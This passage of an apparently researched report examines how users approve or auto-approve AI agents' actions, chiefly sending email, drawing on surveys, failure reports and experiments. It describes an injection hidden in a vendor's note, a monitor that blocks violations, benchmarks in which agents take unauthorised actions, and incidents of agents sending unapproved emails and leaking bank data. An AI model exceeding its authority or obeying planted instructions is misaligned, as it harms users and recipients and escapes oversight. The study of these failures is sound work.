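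Those two figures suggest that people pay somewhat more attention when the stakes are higher, as the theory predicts. But in the same survey, developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than their peers for six of the seven types of action. Developers who review code carefully were also about as likely as others to approve actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). The equivalent in email would be a user who edits a draft carefully but never checks the recipient's address.

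Developers who knew about past incidents weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is evidence against the hope that publicity alone will make ordinary users careful, though it doesn't show that bad news makes people careless.

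All these answers are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

### The 80 auto-approved reports

Another way to study auto-approval is to start from failures. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated impact. The researchers read 100 reports to develop labels for causes, then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

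Eighty reports carry the label "auto-approved", which refers to users switching on "YOLO mode" to allow every action without a prompt. Another 31 labels mark approval prompts that gave users too little information to judge what a command would do. The labels overlap, so a report marked "auto-approved" may also involve a mistake by the model or a faulty guardrail. In 28 reports, the agent lost an instruction when its context was compacted, the same weakness that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested in their email agent.

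The researchers collected only failures and weaknesses, so 80 out of 290, or 28%, is not the rate at which users turn approval off. Showing that auto-approval makes failures more likely would require a comparison with sessions in which nothing went wrong. In Anthropic's data, 20% to 40% of sessions used full auto-approval, but this is weak evidence that auto-approval is no more common among failures than in normal use. The reports cover 13 products over two years, and people who report a lost file may not mention their settings. Some failures also happened with approval switched on. One user repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts.

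### From code to email

No vendor appears to have published how often users turn on auto-send for email or chat, which is the largest gap in the evidence. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026), a survey across 23 markets, has the nearest figure for the general population. It found that 16% of people had used AI that acted on their behalf in the previous six months. That figure covers actions of any kind and could include users who confirmed every message.

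The coding data are a reasonable guide to the direction of change in messaging, but the size of the effect is much harder to infer from them. In both settings, repeated harmless requests should wear down users' attention, and a button that stops the requests is tempting.

Users may review emails better than shell commands because the approval box shows them what the recipient will see. The effects of a shell command can depend on a script the user never opens, whereas a user who remembers the right day for a meeting can see that a reply offers the wrong one. Users may also care more about their reputation with a client than about a folder they can restore from a backup.

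However, email mistakes are harder to discover afterwards, so users could trust an agent more than they should. In the reports of harm to files where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed immediately. But someone whose agent sends a bad email may never hear about it. An agent that sends one bad message a week could therefore look flawless, and its user would have good reason to switch on auto-send.

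Vendors could fill much of this gap from their own records. Claude's Gmail connector can now send mail, with approval on by default, according to Kylon's *Claude can now send Gmail replies, while Cowork expands to paid plans*. Anthropic could presumably count how many users have let it send all their mail without asking, and how many have allowed this only for mail to colleagues. Users can also edit a draft before they approve it, which gives a measure of attention that permission prompts lack. Someone who changes a sentence has almost certainly read it, so a falling edit rate would be an early warning that users were reading less, though it could also mean that the drafts were getting better. Vendors could distinguish the two by planting an occasional wrong date in a test mailbox and checking whether users corrected it.

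## What users say they want

Usage records show that experienced programmers approve fewer actions one by one, but they don't show why. Anthropic interpreted the rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust. Programmers who spoke to researchers in 2026 also gave less flattering reasons. People who use agents for email describe much the same pressures, but some of them respond by refusing to let an agent write for them at all.

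### Why programmers click "allow"

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners, held between June and August, and a survey based on their answers. Of the 115 practitioners who completed the survey, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages describe this group and not programmers in general. The answers are also self-reported.

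About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In interviews, one programmer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled out the time the agent saved. Another worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request repeatedly. A programmer with three hours left before a deadline said, "I'm not going to read anything."

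The researchers conclude that users may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or deadline pressure rather than growing trust. Trust does play some part, since 32% said they watch an agent less closely once it has worked reliably several times. But a vendor that sees only the clicks can't tell whether a user approved out of trust or fatigue.

Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals may misread them. Suppose someone rushes through 30 scheduling replies before a flight, approving them all. The agent might infer that scheduling replies no longer need approval, when the user was only short of time. The researchers advise against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence of what the user will want next time.

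Participants did pay attention to the stakes. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Some 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, while only 23% ruled out letting it delete things. The 59% figure is weak evidence against demand for mail agents, because the question grouped email with other personal data and participants mostly had coding agents in mind, which rarely need access to a mailbox. People who install an agent to answer mail have already decided to let it see their email.

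### Why people let an agent send

The most common complaint is that users get too much email. Siegler used to empty his inbox each day by snoozing messages until later, and thinks he probably spent more time managing email than answering it. Bhatia, who was planning a wedding while working, wasn't getting round to important emails. He connected his Gmail account to Instinct, an always-on personal agent he talks to through WhatsApp. He also had it contact airlines about missing loyalty points and deal with customer support, tasks he would otherwise have kept putting off.

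Users who are far behind on email often won't reply unless the agent does. An agent that asks before sending helps them less, because the unanswered mail can move from the inbox to a queue of drafts awaiting approval.

Some people want agents to work while they are away. One evening in January, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small startup in San Francisco, asked a bot to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and it worked on the task while he slept, according to The Star's *AI agents* (2026). An agent that must ask before it writes to an organiser can't get past the first email on a job like this until its user wakes up.

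Success stories add to the appeal. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, bought a car for a user named AJ Stuyvenberg by negotiating with several dealers over email. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, cites the purchase as an example of the value people get by "throwing caution to the wind". Haggling suits an agent because it takes many short messages, and approving each one would slow every round.

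Mistakes also do unusually little harm in this task. The dealers are strangers whose good opinion the buyer doesn't need, and a clumsy email matters little as long as the buyer still has to agree to the final price. Letting an agent email an employer or a landlord as freely would be much riskier. Willison doesn't mention whether Stuyvenberg read the emails before they went out, so the story shows that an agent can negotiate by email but not that it did so unsupervised.

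Willison concluded that "The demand is real", although he had not dared to install OpenClaw himself. He expected people to take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened, a pattern known as the normalization of deviance, in which each risk that causes no harm makes the next one look normal. Demand has since spread beyond enthusiasts. Azhar (2026) notes in *Your agent, whose interests?* that Meta's Muse became the top free iPhone app in the United States soon after its launch in September.

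Downloads show that people want an assistant, but they don't show that people want it to send email without asking. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Muse found an important message that Lance Ulanoff had missed and drafted a reply. He edited the draft with the agent, which then sent it. Ulanoff got most of the convenience of delegation while still knowing what the email said.

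### Users who keep the send button

Siegler at first kept checking his inbox himself, but after a few months with his agents he was comfortable letting them decide what he needed to see. He still turns down their draft replies, though he doesn't think they are bad. He worries about what he might be "signing up for" and isn't ready for AI to write anything on his behalf.

Siegler also finds it tedious to review the drafts, which has led him to write his own replies. Tedium is usually expected to make people switch to auto-send. The earlier calculation compared sending a draft unread with reviewing it, but left out the option of writing the reply oneself. A user who dislikes both sending drafts unread and reviewing them will stop using the agent to write, and a vendor wouldn't satisfy that user by removing the approval box.

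His case partly supports the prediction that people relax with experience but stay careful where the stakes are high. He relaxed about sorting, where a mistake means a missed email, but stayed careful about writing, where it means saying something he didn't intend. He is only one user, though, and he describes his refusal as "not yet".

Instinct sent a reply to a company's PR representative before Bhatia had approved the wording. The same fault had already alarmed other testers by August, according to the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). Bhatia told the agent always to ask for permission and kept using it. He wants it to ask before taking actions that are sensitive or hard to undo, but he is happy for it to track flight prices without consulting him. His safeguard is an instruction, which an agent can lose or ignore, rather than an enforced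 approval step.

His reaction contrasts with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers who had heard of incidents were no more careful than others. People may become more careful after a mistake in their own mailbox than after reading a news story. However, one participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious.

Businesses have a stronger interest in sending mail at scale, and sales teams have the strongest, but buyers of sales-outreach agents appear to have published very little about running them unattended. The closest evidence is in Sacra's *Autonomy Boundary*, a short digest of interviews with people who use general-purpose agents at work. At Whop, an online marketplace, staff let Anthropic's agent Cowork read Slack and Gmail, update spreadsheets and post summaries to colleagues after a week of spot checks, but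 it leaves emails to partners as drafts.

Other interviewees make a similar distinction. A product marketer lets Cowork post in the company's Slack with little review, but keeps people involved in anything customers will see. A head of product lets OpenAI's Codex move calendar events but still edits outgoing messages. These users have in effect set up selective confirmation for themselves, checking what leaves the company more closely than what stays inside it. This rule is crude, since a message to a colleague can also do harm, but it's easy to apply.

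Sales teams might reasonably choose differently. A company has few partners and needs to keep them, whereas a sales agent may write to thousands of strangers, most of whom will never reply. An awkward email to one of them does the sender very little harm. The interviews in the digest are therefore limited evidence about outreach. The digest also gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how common these habits are.

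### What surveys ask

Few surveys ask about agents that send messages. The closest question comes from a YouGov poll of 1,126 US adult citizens in late June 2026, which asked what people would let AI do without human review or oversight. Some 28% said they definitely or probably would let it handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them. That was the highest share for any task put to the whole sample, tied with negotiating the price of a major purchase.

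The question combined calls with messages and didn't specify a recipient. Someone might let an agent text "running ten minutes late" but not want it to call their mother. The 28% could therefore understate support for letting agents send routine messages without asking and overstate it for delicate ones.

An earlier poll, YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), asked 1,082 US adult citizens in April what they had done with AI. One in five had used it to write an email to someone, and 52% had not and would not consider it. Among people who use AI to write, 22% had it write entire documents or messages that they edited before sending, and 14% had it write entire ones that they sent unedited. Respondents could choose both answers.

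The 14% is about 6% of all adults. Not all of them skipped reading the draft, since a good one may need no changes. But anyone who pastes an AI's text into an email and sends it without looking is sending an unreviewed message by hand, without an agent or an auto-send setting. A confirmation prompt can't do much for these people, because they already press send themselves.

Small changes in survey wording produce very different numbers. Verasight's *2026 Predictions Report* found that 45% of respondents get help from AI with writing or editing their own messages, emails or posts. That is more than double YouGov's figure for writing an email, presumably in part because Verasight's figure includes posts and light editing.

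Surveys about agents in general vary even more. Storable (2026), which sells property-management software, surveyed 1,000 employed US adults in July and found that 64% had had AI complete a real action for them in the previous six months. Its examples include personal messages, appointments and purchases. The corresponding figure in EY's survey across 23 markets was 16%. Employed Americans may well use such AI more than people elsewhere, but a fourfold gap suggests that respondents also differed in what they counted as AI acting for them.

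Only 8% of Storable's respondents would let an agent handle every scenario in the survey without a human. Australians were even warier. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a Conjointly survey of 1,442 adults, half of whom would not let an agent do any of ten common activities without checking first. Only 25% would hand over even the most popular activity, adding items to a shopping list.

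People can seem reckless or timid about trusting agents, depending on the question they are asked. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, describes a report by the consultancy Accenture in which 74% of people trust a personal agent more than their best friend, but only one in ten trust agents to complete transactions without approval. The question about transactions is far more useful for designing an approval step because it concerns something the agent would do.

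### Why answers and settings differ

Nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully, while few of the testers in Anthropic's coding study rejected the planted command. These were different groups in different situations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people overestimate how carefully they check.

People can also answer a survey honestly and later choose a setting that seems to contradict their answer. When asked about an agent that replies to all their messages, they may think of the worst email it could send. When asked to approve a reply to a plumber, they think about that reply, and "always allow" looks harmless.

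People also have more time to think when they answer a survey than when they approve an agent's messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier study in which participants could set standing rules for an agent in advance and chose "ask" for most of them. That choice is sensible, but it postpones each decision until the agent is partway through a job, when the user may be busy with something else. Other users never choose a setting, so someone who dislikes auto-send can still end up with it if it is the default.

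*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software. The survey found that 68% use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but half were uncomfortable with an agent using their card for a purchase they had requested. Many of the uncomfortable respondents must also be weekly users, since the two groups add up to more than 100%. These findings are compatible because someone can use an agent to find a restaurant without wanting it to pay.

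The people who write about agents aren't typical users. Siegler runs several at once to compare them, and Bhatia and Ulanoff review technology for a living. They are more willing than most people to hand their email over to an agent, but they also look for faults, know where to find the settings and have readers who enjoy both enthusiasm and alarm. An ordinary user might never notice that an agent had sent a reply early. The reviewers' accounts are good evidence of the reasons users have, but they are not a reliable guide to how common those reasons are.

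People who use AI regularly answer polls about it very differently from everyone else. Among those who use it at least daily, 52% told YouGov they would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use it. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,501 US adults in May, daily users differed from the country as a whole by 20 to 40 points on nearly every question, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

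Those gaps could exist because using AI makes people more comfortable with it, or because people who were already comfortable started using it earlier. In the first case, demand for auto-send will grow as agents spread. In the second, newcomers who install a chart-topping app will be more cautious than the enthusiasts before them, and vendors will have more reason to keep asking before sending. Both effects are probably at work. To separate them, researchers would need to survey the same people before they get an agent and again six months later, and compare their answers with the settings they use. They should also specify who the message is for, because letting an agent reply to your boss is different from letting it confirm a haircut.

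## Experiments: whether confirmation helps, how often agents overstep, and how recipients react

Experiments that assign people to a setting can separate its effect from the kind of person who would choose it, which surveys and usage records can't do. The most useful experiment would give one group an email agent that asks before each send and another group one that doesn't, then count the bad messages, but nobody appears to have published one. Most existing experiments use simulated tasks, and only one of those below had an agent actually send an email for someone.

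### When extra checks save time

Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent, so that they could fix its speed and accuracy for each task. The agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Participants did each task twice with similar content, once with checks at well-chosen points along the way and once with a single check at the end. They finished 13.5% sooner with the checks along the way.

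Checks along the way cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229, because they saved more time on repairs than they added in confirmations. If the agent fails to replace an out-of-stock item at the second step and nobody looks until the eighth, the user has to search the whole history for the mistake, and the agent has to repeat everything that followed it. With the checks, people spent 17% less time finding errors and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work. Each check was also 38% quicker, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

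Extra checks cut the total time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, a far higher rate than anyone would accept from an agent that answers mail, so the result is more relevant to long, error-prone jobs, such as researching 200 prospective customers, than to short replies.

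Both versions included at least one check, so neither resembles auto-send. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier systems, including CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents did better with a person's help than alone. Those results are closer to a comparison between confirmation and no confirmation, but people using those systems could pause the agent or reject its plan as well as approve a step.

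Most of Zhou's participants (77%) disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their work. They wanted more checks on tasks they considered important, such as planning a trip, and fewer on buying groceries, even though the agent often failed at that task. Email users could make the same mistake by skipping checks on scheduling replies, which seem easy but contain dates that an agent can get wrong.

### What reviewers catch

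In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more informative approval prompt helps people catch harmful requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the totals-only rule.

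The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the prompt. Each person made 12 decisions on requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
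| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the barest prompt, people stopped 45% of the harmful requests, all of which would have gone ahead under auto-send without some other safeguard. Most of the further improvement came from showing people more information. The last version added a sentence explaining, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This may also have helped, but the evidence is weak because each group had 20 people. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

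The consequence version of the prompt takes longer to read, so it isn't worth using for every message. It added about 17 seconds per decision compared with the short description and caught another 31 in every 100 harmful requests. If one request in 200 is harmful and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, as in the earlier calculation, the extra time is worthwhile once a harmful send costs more than about $91.

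That estimate assumes people notice one bad request in 200 as reliably as one in two, which is almost certainly wrong, given that testers in Anthropic's coding study rejected only 13.6% of the planted commands. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. Their ranking of the prompts is therefore more useful than the percentages, although it too needs a larger trial.

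People can also check an agent's work and still miss the problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied substantially. Similarly, an email user might reread a reply and fix a comma without checking the calendar to see whether Tuesday is free. An edit is good evidence that someone read a draft, but it doesn't show that they checked the facts in it.

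Software may be better at some of this work. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracked where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's stated limits. In simulated attacks with two small open-weight models, the monitor cut violations from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. It also prevented four of 120 legitimate runs from finishing with each model.

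However, the monitor had a complete record of the agent's actions and a written statement of what the user allowed. When the record was incomplete and the monitor blocked anything it was unsure of, only 76.7% of the legitimate runs finished. The researchers suggest sending those uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing, but they haven't tested this form of selective confirmation with reviewers.

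### An email sent without a preview

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) is the study closest to everyday messaging. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw for five tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. They worked with a test email account and invented documents. OpenClaw sent the email without first showing it to the students.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Their trust averaged 3.10 for the email and at least 3.80 for the other tasks. All 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told OpenClaw to send the message once it was written and still thought it should have paused for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this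 reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without explicit approval.

They argue that the students reacted to an irreversible action that another person would see, and that high stakes alone don't produce the same response. Their high-stakes comparison was choosing the final version of an assignment, where the wish for approval averaged only 2.40. But OpenClaw named the file without submitting it, so the student could still check. The email task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the others, which may partly explain the lower trust.

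The students' reaction complicates the two-vendor model, in which buyers who judge an agent by its first day prefer one that doesn't ask. The students were new to these agents, and after one unannounced send they wanted an approval box. But they handled only one email in a 45-minute session, and might have felt differently after 40 emails. No group used a version of OpenClaw that asked before sending, so the study shows that students wanted confirmation but not what effect it would have. A vendor might still make the best first impression by asking about the first few messages and offering auto-send later.

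### How often agents exceed their authority

Users would have less reason to check what agents send if agents reliably stayed within their instructions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped. Each task came with a list of actions the user had not authorised. A run counted as overstepping if the agent took any of them, whether or not anyone was harmed.

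In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply that contains sensitive code. The user never gave it permission to post, so the run counts as overstepping even though the agent completed the task.

Overstepping in this sense differs from sending a message unreviewed. A user who turns on auto-send has authorised the agent to send messages unread, so a routine reply stays within its authority even if it offers the wrong day. An agent can also overstep without sending anything, for example by deleting emails when the user only asked which ones could be deleted.

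The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of them. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3.

Three of the models completed about 95% of the tasks, but being good at the task didn't keep agents within their authority. They overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, almost the same rate as in all runs. Raising the reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, although it seemed to make GPT-5.6 Sol overstep less and Claude Sonnet 5 overstep more.

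In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The ordinary pressure could be a vague request, an urgent-looking item next to the one the user mentioned, or a person without authority who made an extra step sound reasonable. All of these are common in an inbox, and a filter that looks only for attacks will miss them.

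The agents could contact a simulated user, who refused anything outside the original request. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask and may have done so mostly when they had already noticed a limit.

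Agents that decide for themselves when to ask may also ask too late. In 68.4% of the 313 overstepping runs that included a question to the user, the first question came after the first unauthorised action. This is a good reason to prefer an enforced gate.

### Why 19.2% is not a rate for everyday mail

Zhang and colleagues based their 286 tasks on known failures and included some pressure to overstep in every one. Malicious text appears in 118 of them. The tasks cover ten fields, from healthcare to entertainment, and many do not involve messages. The researchers also deliberately left the unauthorised action available in the test environment, whereas a real product might have blocked it.

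If one email job in 50 contained a comparable temptation, and the agent overstepped in 19.2% of those jobs and never in the others, it would overstep in about 0.4% of all jobs, or roughly once a week for a user with 40 jobs a day. The one in 50 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure.

The test could also understate the problem. It counted only the actions on each task's list, so it missed anything else an agent did without permission. Runs lasted about five minutes, while an always-on personal agent works for months and has many more chances to overstep. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. For 24.3% of the pairs of agent and task, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three runs.

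Coding benchmarks report similar rates. *SNARE* (2026) found that 19.51% of harmless coding tasks led agents to take unauthorised actions. The agreement means little, because SNARE's scenarios were also designed to provoke overstepping, and a milder set would have produced a lower number.

Comparisons within a benchmark are more informative. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent never overstepped when the prompt included that statement, but overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks when the researchers removed it. An explicit limit therefore seems to work well while the model can see it. However, few people write one when they ask an agent to clear an inbox, and compaction can drop it if they do.

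The same benchmark offers some support for building approval into the product. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions much more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Zhang and colleagues also used OpenHands, but in an environment that didn't block unauthorised actions. Its rate there was 18.1%, barely below the 19.6% and 19.7% of the other two harnesses. The approval step could explain why OpenHands did so much better in one benchmark than the other, but the tasks and models also differed.

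### When recipients learn that AI was involved

Even a message that stays within the agent's authority may bother the person who receives it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses having used AI. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Rewording the disclosure, making it mandatory or telling people about the AI beforehand didn't prevent the loss of trust. But the researchers write in a University of Arizona article that their findings suggest trust falls even more when someone else exposes the AI use.

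Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, using another experiment with written scenarios. They found that disclosure made a person's way of working seem less normal, which in turn made the person seem less committed and less authentic. Observers may take the use of AI to mean that someone is avoiding effort. That concern should be especially strong when the sender never opened the message, although the experiment didn't test this.

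Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman's 2025 study is closer to workplace email. They surveyed 1,100 professionals, according to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, and asked them about a congratulatory message from a supervisor. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, reports that 83% considered the supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little, compared with 40% to 52% when AI had done much of the writing, even though people generally found the AI-assisted messages polished and professional.

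Congratulations and apologies are hard cases for AI because much of their value lies in someone having taken the trouble to write them. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) used hypothetical messages of apology or blame and found that an AI label made a message less informative about the sender's moral character. An agent that moves a meeting isn't expressing any feeling, so the recipient has less reason to care who chose the words. It would therefore be a mistake to apply Cardon and Coman's percentages to scheduling mail.

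Disclosure doesn't always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news writing, found that the effect depended on how much detail readers received about the use of AI. However, trust in news content differs somewhat from trust in a colleague.

Most of these studies asked people to judge a described situation. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) looked at live text conversations with "smart replies", short suggestions that a user can pick and send. *Human 2.0?* (2026), a review of research on AI and relationships, reports that the suggestions sped up conversation and sometimes made partners seem more cooperative. But people tended to think less of a partner they suspected of using AI.

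### Messages nobody read

All of these experiments concern messages written with help from AI, rather than messages sent without anyone reading them. Someone who picks a smart reply sees it before it goes out, and a supervisor who lets AI write most of an email may still read and approve every word. No published experiment appears to have told recipients that nobody read a message before it was sent and measured how they reacted.

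The closest evidence comes from surveys of people who receive AI-assisted work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534 on what they want from human and AI co-workers. Of the reasons respondents gave for rating AI lower on qualities such as owning the outcome, 59% were that people had to remain accountable. One respondent wanted AI to make no final changes until someone had confirmed them.

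The paper also cites a survey in which 38% of American desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. Recipients estimated that dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month. Users ignore this kind of burden on recipients when they decide whether to check a draft. But the senders may have read the workslop before passing it on, so these figures don't isolate the effect of skipping review.

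The penalty may be larger when nobody has read a message before it is sent. *Human 2.0?* concludes that people object less to AI itself than to feeling that the sender has outsourced personal effort, and a sender who hasn't even read the message has made almost no effort. But businesses have sent automatic appointment reminders for years without offending recipients, so the penalty probably depends on whether the recipient expected personal attention.

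A simple experiment could test how recipients react by showing people the same email and telling them that the sender wrote it, that an agent wrote it and the sender approved it, or that an agent sent it without the sender reading it. Researchers should include a version with a wrong date, because a mistake might change how the three cases rank. A sender who approved the error looks careless, while one who never saw it might look worse or might escape blame by pointing to the agent. *Human 2.0?* describes an experiment in which people tended to blame the AI when conversations went badly. If recipients accept that excuse, a bad email harms the user less, and the user risks less by switching confirmation off.

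For now, recipients usually can't tell whether anyone approved a message, so they are about as suspicious of a user who checks every draft as of one who checks none, unless a mistake reveals the lack of checking. The loss of trust found in these experiments therefore gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, but little extra reason to read what it sends.

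## Case reports of messages nobody reviewed

In the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues, the agent sent the unapproved email from a test account, and it could do no harm. Since late 2025, people have described agents that wrote to colleagues, spouses and strangers, and in one disputed case to the FBI, without anyone reading the message first. These reports can show that a failure happened, and sometimes how, but many rely on one person's word.

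### An early send and an alleged one

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the venture capital firm Moxxie Ventures, connected her email to Instinct in August 2026, while the agent was still in a private test. She wrote in a public post that one night it "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first" (quoted in The AI Downside, *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved*, 2026). She then disconnected her email. TechCrunch reported the complaint on 24 August. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the case as *Incident 1674* and dates it 21 August, but doesn't name the recipient.

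An enforced approval step would have held the email, so either Instinct had no such step for it or a broader permission had already let it through.

Stanton said the email itself did no harm, and under Horvitz's rule an agent should go ahead when D, the damage from an unwanted action, is close to zero. But Stanton had learned that the agent might write to anyone in her name without asking, and the next email might do harm. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero", she wrote. A vendor can therefore lose a user over an unapproved message that did the user no harm. Bhatia, whose Instinct also sent a reply too early, told it to ask in future and kept using it.

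Instinct's maker, Spear Street Technology, said it took testers' security concerns seriously and had changed the product to block certain actions, according to the AI Incident Database. That leaves open whether every email now needs approval. The complaints didn't visibly deter investors. The AI Downside cites reports that the company's valuation rose about fivefold within weeks, to around $2.5 billion, while testers were posting them.

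Disconnecting the mailbox stops further sends, but the agent may keep data it has already collected. Another tester, Claire Vo, received a summary of her inbox hours after she disconnected Instinct from her Google account. The bot told her it kept her emails in plain text for later searches. A model's description of its own storage isn't reliable evidence, but the summary shows that the agent still had information from her inbox.

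The FBI case is much less certain. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's claim that ChatGPT used their linked Gmail account to email the FBI without permission. The claim spread in September, and people argued online about how much access AI should have to personal accounts.

A copy in the Sent folder would show that the message left the account, but not whether anyone approved it, because an email looks the same whether the user clicked a box, granted a standing permission a week earlier or knew nothing about it. Settling the question would require the record of the agent's tool calls and any approvals, which OpenAI is best placed to supply. Until then the case is an allegation. If it is true, it is worse than Stanton's because the recipient was a law enforcement agency, which may keep the message and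 act on it whatever the sender says afterwards.

### Access that reached further than the user meant

Shane Mac, a technology chief executive, connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an xAI agent. Ancell (2026) reports in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* that Mac's bank balances and spending then appeared in his company's Slack. The leak happened after Mac's agents shared one cloud computer.

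The product's manuals help explain how that could happen. A user can run several Bots, each with its own job, and they all use the same browser, though the user might think of them as separate employees. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* explains that signing in to a site for one Bot makes the session available to the others. Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* adds that files on the shared computer aren't isolated either, and that files and sign-ins can remain there after the user deletes a Bot. Someone who lets a finance Bot into a bank account may therefore have also let in the Bot that posts to Slack. The figures could have travelled through the browser session or a saved file.

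Grok Bot hands the computer to the user for single sign-on, bank card verification and sites that require a human. These pauses control what the agent can access, but not what happens to the information afterwards. A user who has just completed a bank's security check could easily feel that care is no longer needed.

An approval box on the Slack post would probably have worked in Mac's case, because few people would overlook their own bank balance in a message to their staff. Cursor advises users to back safety limits with approvals and automatic review rules instead of relying on the Bot's memory. Mac could have the post deleted, but colleagues who had read it would still know his balance.

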